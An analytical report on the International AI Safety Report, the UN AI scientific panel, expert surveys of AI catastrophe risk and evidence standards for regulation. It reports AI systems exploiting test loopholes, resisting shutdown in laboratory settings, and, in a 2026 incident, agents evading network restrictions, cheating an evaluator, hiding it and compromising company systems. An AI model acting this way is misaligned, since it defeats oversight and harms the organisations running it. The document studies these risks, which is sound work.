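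Other parts of the record count against his claim that research made the overall controversy worse. Crop experiments removed one of the original fears about acid rain, and lake sediments gave researchers a way to test Krug's explanation against its rival. NAPAP raised its threshold for damage from pH 5 to pH 6 after scientists criticised it. On these narrower questions, research and open review brought the experts closer together. The claim is also hard to test, because the Reagan administration opposed controls from the start and would probably have found reasons to delay without NAPAP. The programme did make delay easier to defend, because officials could always say that the results were on their way.

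## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel on AI

The two international assessments of AI are produced much faster than the first assessment from America's acid rain programme, which took seven years. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026, and the United Nations panel on AI published its first report four months after its first meeting.

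### Who wrote the February 2026 report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under him, and Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had "full discretion" over the content.

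Outside specialists read the early drafts. An advisory panel, a group of senior academics, and representatives of companies and civil society organisations then commented on the whole text. The advisory panel consisted of nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. It gave only technical feedback, and government nominees could not veto any of the text.

The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers incorporated reviewers' comments "where appropriate". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, but it carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or any government. The report makes no policy recommendations.

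The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the report narrowed its scope because high uncertainty about these risks makes careful analysis especially useful, and because the UN panel was going to cover a wider range of issues.

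Uncertainty was also why the International AI Safety Report included forecasts. An assessment normally summarises existing studies, but nobody can study a system that does not exist yet, so the report used scenarios and forecasts from new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. This range may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but almost any outcome would fall within it.

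### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

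The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and the military use of AI in biological or chemical weapons. The panel can still consider whether AI might help a terrorist group make a pathogen.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

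| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2023 summit at Bletchley Park | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Authors | More than 30 writers | 40 appointed members |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | Appoint the members |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
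| Between reports | Key updates | Thematic briefs |

The preliminary report shows some signs of haste. Its summary compares jobs in 2018 with those of 1945, while the economics chapter gives the earlier year as 1940. It also describes an increase from 20 or 30 security fixes a month to 423 as a surge of 1,000 per cent, but the increase is at least 1,300 per cent. These slips do not affect any important finding, but a longer review would probably have caught them.

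### What "broad consensus" can hide

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the content of its preliminary report as "a broad consensus among its members" in the disclaimer, and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

A disclaimer like this is reasonable for 40 people from different disciplines and countries, but readers can learn little from it about any particular claim. Suppose a report contains 100 findings, and each of the 40 members rejects five. The disclaimer would be equally true if the 200 objections were spread evenly, so that each finding had the support of 38 members, or if they all concerned the same ten findings, so that half the panel rejected each of those ten.

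Some of the earlier panels printed dissents, including Clair Patterson's on lead and Fred Singer's on acid rain. The preliminary report contains no minority statements and does not identify the findings that members disputed.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that this falls short of the panel's mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. They call the result "smoothed". That is fair of the disclaimer but less so of the economics chapter, where the panel sets out competing forecasts and explains why they differ.

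The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, does not claim consensus. Its writers decide what to include, and they record disagreement by describing rival views or giving a range of outcomes. Readers can see that experts disagree, but they can't tell whether the writers disagreed with each other.

### Loss of control, biological misuse and jobs

Both assessments discuss loss of control, which the UN panel later defined as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction. In February they reported that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers might release a system without noticing that it was dangerous.

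In July the UN panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. In laboratory settings, AI systems had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These statements concern whether AI can behave in this way and whether current tests would detect it, and the two assessments largely agree on those points. Neither statement estimates the chance of a serious loss of control.

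Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This reversed the Kehoe rule, because the companies took precautions without waiting for proof of danger.

The UN panel writes that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. This is compatible with the February account. Experts can agree that a model gives useful advice about a pathogen and still disagree about how many more people could use that advice to cause an epidemic, because they would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

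The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. The International AI Safety Report treats labour-market effects as a systemic risk, separate from misuse and malfunctions. The UN panel cites an American study in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to other workers. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Differences between the studies' methods could also explain part of the contrast.

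Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy differ even more. The panel cites a conservative estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. In a large survey that the panel also cites, experts disagreed mostly about how the economy would absorb AI, rather than how far AI would advance.

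### Where the UN panel will not draw conclusions

The panel gives seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions:

- **Productivity:** whether faster work on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy.
- **Jobs:** what overall effect AI will have on employment, and whether any new work will be good and widely available.
- **Biological and chemical misuse:** how much AI increases the danger from groups other than states, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.
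- **Environment:** how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, because there is no standard way to measure or report this.
- **Supply chain:** the full effects of mining, making chips, labelling data and disposing of hardware.
- **Governance:** whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work in practice.
- **People and society:** how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in culture, autonomy or trust.

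In most of these cases, the panel accepts that an effect exists or is plausible but is unsure how large it is. For governance, it is unsure whether controls work. The list omits loss of control, even though the panel has no reliable estimate of how likely loss of control's worst outcomes are. The panel describes the list as a set of examples, so the omission does not mean it considers the question settled.

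### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments use the phrase "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues say that acting too early could entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data could leave people exposed to harm. The UN panel emphasises the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decision.

The February version gives a government a reason to hold back, while the July version mostly gives it a reason to act. A government that follows the February version would want rules it can easily change. The UN panel does acknowledge the risk of error, saying that decisions made now have "insufficient scientific grounding".

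Lead and CFCs, which did harm slowly, posed part of this dilemma too. AI is also harder to study because it keeps changing. Tetraethyl lead was the same chemical in 1976 as in 1926, so an old experiment on it was still relevant. By the time researchers publish a study of an AI model, the developer may have replaced it with a more capable one.

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests tests that researchers update as models improve, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Its examples include an EU requirement for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. This requirement would produce evidence, like the kind of rule that revealed the illegal CFC-11 emissions.

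### How quickly the findings aged

In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal using software tools, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure was under ten minutes. By December 2026, leading agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

These two statements use different standards, since "often" is a lower bar than "reliably", but a rough calculation shows how fast the figure was changing. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the tasks that agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour in February would have become between 80 and 170 minutes by December. A minister who still relied on the February figure in December would have badly underestimated what agents could do, even if progress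 had not sped up.

The panel tried to allow for this in July. It reported that agents outperformed human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. It warned that these results were "a floor, not a ceiling" because systems had improved since the tests.

The evidence on loss of control changed too. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines how agents behaved when OpenAI trained and tested them on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts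 AI models.

The incident began before the panel published its July report, but the report's examples of AI systems resisting shutdown came from laboratories. Better academic research would not have uncovered the new evidence, because it was inside a company. The February report's general warning about loopholes in tests held up much better than its figure for half-hour tasks, which suggests that a statement about the direction of a problem can remain useful after the measurements behind it are out of date.

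Both bodies publish shorter documents to keep up with developments in AI. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), published in October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. A second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in November, covered safeguards and reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past them about half the time given ten attempts.

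The UN panel's second thematic brief appeared in November 2026. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises its argument that countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models themselves. It also notes that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data, so a model that passes tests in English may be less safe in those languages.

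The panel's thematic briefs are quicker to produce than its annual reports, but Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they receive less scientific scrutiny. The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York.

### Did the September brief blame the wrong thing?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel misread the incident. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because a harmful shortcut is the logical result when a company gives an agent a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly. They also object to phrases such as "willingly took the risk", which make the agents sound like people with motives and draw attention away from the company.

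The panel had partly anticipated this. In its brief, it explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Tucker and his co-authors quote this passage but reply that the panel then attributes motives anyway. They have a point about the language, although both sides accept that OpenAI's decisions led to the incident.

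The more important disagreement is about how to prevent another one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the brief, calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation". If that is the whole explanation, competent engineering should prevent a repeat, and making companies pay for damage would encourage such engineering. The panel's more serious concern is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals nobody intended and lead them to hide what they are doing. Safeguards that contain this year's agents might then fail against more capable ones.

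One incident cannot show which is right, because it involved both weak security and conflicting goals. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reports that some experts consider human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The critics think liability for ordinary corporate misconduct is reason enough to act and would avoid relying on that dispute. The press release was less restrained than the brief, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

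### Dependence on company data

The UN panel writes that the companies under evaluation largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues reply that the panel then relies on the same kind of evidence for its claims about what AI can do, without explaining how it corrects for possible bias.

The criticism is strongest where a claim has only one source. Much of the panel's account of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, comes from Anthropic's own publications. But the panel also cites Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and used the model to look for flaws. The figure of 423 security fixes in a single month comes from Mozilla, and other programmers can inspect the fixes. The ozone panel similarly relied on engineers from companies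 that bought CFCs, who could test a claim about a solvent themselves.

For the September brief, the panel used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face together with an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An outside investigation improves on a company's account alone, but it still depends on how much access the company allows.

The critics also want to know more about the panel's funding and its members' interests. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the UN panel, but its preliminary report omits how much each gives and on what conditions, and contains no declarations of interests by individual members. The critics stress that these omissions are not evidence of improper influence. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents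 of the project.

Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. IARC would keep such people out of its evaluations. One argument for including them is that DuPont's managers had one of their own scientists on the Ozone Trends Panel and accepted its findings within days. But readers need to know who wrote which part to judge the balance.

### One chair for two assessments

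Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the February report. The UN panel cites that report for several central points, including the evidence dilemma and society's dependence on the goodwill of developers.

Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weak evidence that either is right. By Miller's standard, it would be stronger evidence if the two bodies did not share a leader, some advisers and many sources. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues make a related complaint that the UN report's focus on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of the panel's most prominent members. They say they do not doubt those members' integrity, but want to know how the panel chose its priorities.

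This complaint seems overstated as a description of the July report. Two of its seven domain chapters deal with human rights, information, culture and child safety, and much of the rest concerns unequal access to AI. Bengio also co-chairs the panel with Ressa, and it has 38 other members. The field is small enough that it would be hard to form two groups of leading experts with no members in common.

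Robert Watson, who also led more than one assessment, generally avoided taking a public position on regulating CFCs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying at the July launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He chose to emphasise a risk that experts dispute more than most of the report's other subjects, though he was not recommending a policy.

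### Governments at arm's length

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. Oweke explains that the UN panel has no equivalent arrangement. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write its procedures.

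Governments may find it easier to ignore findings they had no part in producing. They largely ignored the 1995 Global Biodiversity Assessment for a similar reason. Oweke once negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted the closer link, but others outside the bloc share the concern.

Distance from governments also has advantages. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, and an assessment of AI agents that took that long would be useless. The ozone panels worked well without line-by-line government approval. However, the Montreal Protocol required governments to use the ozone assessments when they reviewed their controls, and no AI treaty gives the UN panel's reports a similar role.

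Tucker, Dignum and colleagues asked whether governments filter the panel's findings. According to the September press release, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel's administrative support is less clearly separate from the UN. Oweke reports that member states did not want to leave this support to the UN's digital technology office, but that office now helps coordinate the secretariat. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

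#### The American position

The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members. According to the UN record, the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 after the United States asked for a recorded vote. AP (2026) reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States one of the two countries against. The remaining members of the 193-seat Assembly abstained or did not vote. UNRIC, a UN information centre, reported in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* that the United States objected to the mandate as an overreach. The EU (2026), by contrast, congratulated the co-chairs when they appeared before the Assembly in June.

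The United States is also missing from the February report's list of governments that nominated advisers, although China is on it. American expertise is still well represented, since American companies and academics reviewed the text and two Americans sit on the UN panel.

American opposition matters more than a single vote out of 193. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 elsewhere. The panel cannot compel these developers to hand over their test results, and the American government, which is in the best position to do so, voted against appointing the panel members who would analyse them.

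Other critics object to what the panel left out. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI omits the people who design and train the systems. He finds this inconsistent with the panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticizes the panel for identifying the concentration of computing power and data without recommending reforms to redistribute them. The panel could adopt a better definition, but its mandate does not allow it to prescribe reforms.

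## How far experts disagree about AI risk, and over what

Neither of the two international assessments gives a probability for an AI catastrophe, but individual researchers often do. They call such an estimate a "p(doom)", though they differ on what counts as doom and by when. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as someone whose estimate is below 0.01 per cent. Definitions and deadlines are easily lost when estimates are repeated. For example, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's statement but then gives the deadline as 2030.

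### Surveys of AI researchers

The usual baseline is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They wrote to about 20,000 authors who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the methods by Grace's organisation, gives the wording. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

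| Cause named in the question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could ruin humanity, so the estimate for loss of control should not be higher than the estimate for AI advances in general. Grace's team assigned the versions of the question at random, so the three groups probably held similar views and the wording changed their answers.

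Answers also varied widely around the medians. For the first version, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even among people who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

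Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who said they had hardly considered the subject.

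Who is asked can matter far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the talk began.

Newer surveys mostly ask different questions, so they can't show whether researchers have become more worried since 2023:

- Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their reasons for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). About 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
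- Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics doubted explosive growth more than people at the leading companies did.
- For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 risks. Even assuming practical precautions, they gave every one more than a 5 per cent likelihood of catastrophic harm. The list includes environmental damage and unemployment, so these are not estimates of extinction.
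- More than half of the researchers in a survey that Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is a view about policy, and people with quite different estimates of the danger could share it.

Field found that experts fell into two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning about them may make people worry, or people who find the danger implausible may not bother to read about it.

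### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether better information would close the gap. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, gave a median of about 2 per cent.

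In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group consisted of AI experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. This is called an adversarial collaboration, because opponents design the test together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares their median estimates of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers:

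| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After two months, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Estimates had moved little, and many participants said the debate was not the reason for the change. This counts against the idea that sceptics are unconcerned only because they haven't heard the arguments.

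The participants then looked for a "crux", a question that events would answer by 2030 and whose answer would bring the two groups closer. For each candidate question, they estimated how likely each answer was and what they would believe about 2100 if that answer proved correct. One of the strongest candidates was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would close about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

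That figure is so low partly because the sceptics' estimates start so close to zero. A sceptic who went from 0.12 to 1 per cent after an alarming test would have multiplied the estimate by about eight, but would still be 19 points below the concerned group.

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics see a real chance of disaster over that period. Much of the dispute may therefore be about timing. But the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the longer period.

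Two small groups chosen because they disagreed can reveal why people hold opposite views, but not how common each view is.

### The expert panel, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, to get a broader picture, the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 people working at policy think tanks.

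Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

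| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how large a disaster would become. Some thought smaller accidents would first prompt governments to adopt protective rules. Because these forecasters assumed regulation in their low estimates, a minister could not consistently cite those estimates as a reason not to regulate.

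The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of a smaller disaster, one killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, so their scepticism in earlier studies was not a general belief that AI is harmless.

Experts and superforecasters both now expect AI to matter more than they did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares their answers from 2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040. Experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030.

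An early LEAP question asked what share of panellists would later say that the rapid-progress scenario for 2030 best matched events. The panel's answer was 23 per cent, which readers took as the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who was sure that rapid progress would not happen could still answer 23 per cent, expecting some colleagues to judge otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording, as the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP* records.

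### What they disagree about

Sorting these results by the five questions shows that experts are furthest apart on the size of the harm:

| Question | State of opinion | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can it cause harm? | Most accept that AI could cause a deadly accident; they dispute whether it could end humanity | Tests of dangerous abilities, in part |
| Is exposure or change occurring? | Agreement that AI is improving, but not on how fast it will continue to | Measurements over the next few years |
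| Is harm occurring because of it? | Disputes over smaller harms, such as lost jobs; no global catastrophe has occurred | Incident reports and employment data |
| How large is the harm? | From about 0.1% to 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Very little in advance |
| Would a given control reduce it at acceptable cost? | Wide disagreement about which controls would work and what delay would cost | Trials of controls, together with value judgements |

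Some of these disputes will end by 2030, when everyone will know whether AI can do eight-hour software tasks, and probably whether it has caused a major accident. The adversarial collaboration suggests that most of the gap will remain, because people disagree about what those answers would imply.

The remaining disagreement depends heavily on starting assumptions. Someone who notes that no technology has ever wiped out humanity will want a lot of evidence before expecting AI to do so. Someone else may start from the fact that humans, as the most intelligent species, have driven many others to extinction. Both can accept every test result and still disagree widely, because neither comparison is obviously the right one.

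Values matter mainly in the fifth question. Rapid progress could also save lives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible gains. People who agreed completely about the danger could still disagree about whether to delay those gains, depending on how they weigh patients alive now against future generations.

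### Whose forecasts came true

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so people often judge forecasters by their shorter-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions about various risks and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to advances that later happened, and experts had given 24.6 per cent.

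Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion in October after reviewing 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

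A few forecasts erred the other way. Progress has been slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes an especially fast route to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75 per cent.

This record matters for forecasts of catastrophe because they depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose a forecaster accepts the LEAP medians for 2100 and considers only the slow and rapid scenarios. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 per cent would raise the chance of catastrophe from 3.6 to 6.8 per cent. A forecaster who has underestimated the speed of AI progress in the past has some reason to make such a change. However, company leaders are not necessarily also the best judges of catastrophe, since predicting a test score takes different knowledge from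 predicting whether people will lose control of AI.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, even though they underestimated what AI would be able to do. Their errors on capabilities are less independent than they look, because Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and anyone who bet against it would have been wrong about many tests at once. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" that top forecasters underestimate every year, but adds that some experts see no problem to explain.

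If humanity is still thriving in 2100, that would be weak evidence for the sceptics' view. The sceptics gave that outcome a 99.88 per cent chance and the concerned group gave it 80 per cent, so it would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of similar houses, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Human extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no theory from which to calculate its probability. In their view, any estimate is therefore a personal judgement that looks more scientific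 when written as a number. They also think a government that imposes costly restrictions owes people reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet that standard.

AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the risk of extinction fell by a factor of almost a million. AI Impacts responds that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that a person who meant 0.0001 per cent would have answered 0 or 1 per cent in an ordinary survey, not 5 per cent. That is a fair defence of the survey's median, but opinions that can shift so much with how the question is asked are a poor basis for precise calculations.

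AI Impacts also makes the main argument for using probabilities, which is that governments cannot avoid guessing. For example, a rule that cost $20 billion and halved the chance of a $10 trillion disaster would be worth the money if the chance without the rule were above 0.4 per cent. An official who accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody writes the number down. The official does not need to know whether the chance is 2 or 10 per cent, because both justify the rule, but does need to decide whether it is nearer to 2 or 0.12 per cent.

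Describing risks in words can hide such differences. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader might take that to mean 1 per cent and another 30 per cent. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers let others check who has been right about AI progress.

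This reply is stronger on how officials should think than on how they should justify a law. The $20 billion example works only if officials also know how much the rule would reduce the danger, and experts dispute that too. A company that has to pay for the rule can still ask why the government's guess should count for more than its own.

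## The dispute over how much evidence AI regulation needs

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

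People disagree about what a government should do while evidence is missing, and about whether anyone will ever produce it if they don't have to, though hardly anyone opposes basing policy on evidence.

### The argument against a high bar

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates will neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and the company fixed the fault without publishing a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may still describe members of that group in subtly worse terms, which a test for insults would miss. Rare disasters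 may give no warning in the data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

Researchers are another source of bias. Western researchers who study fairness tend to concentrate on race and gender, and may overlook caste, religion and language, which matter a great deal in India. A review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that performance appeared as a value far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. Many researchers also work for the companies that regulation would affect, or have taken money from them.

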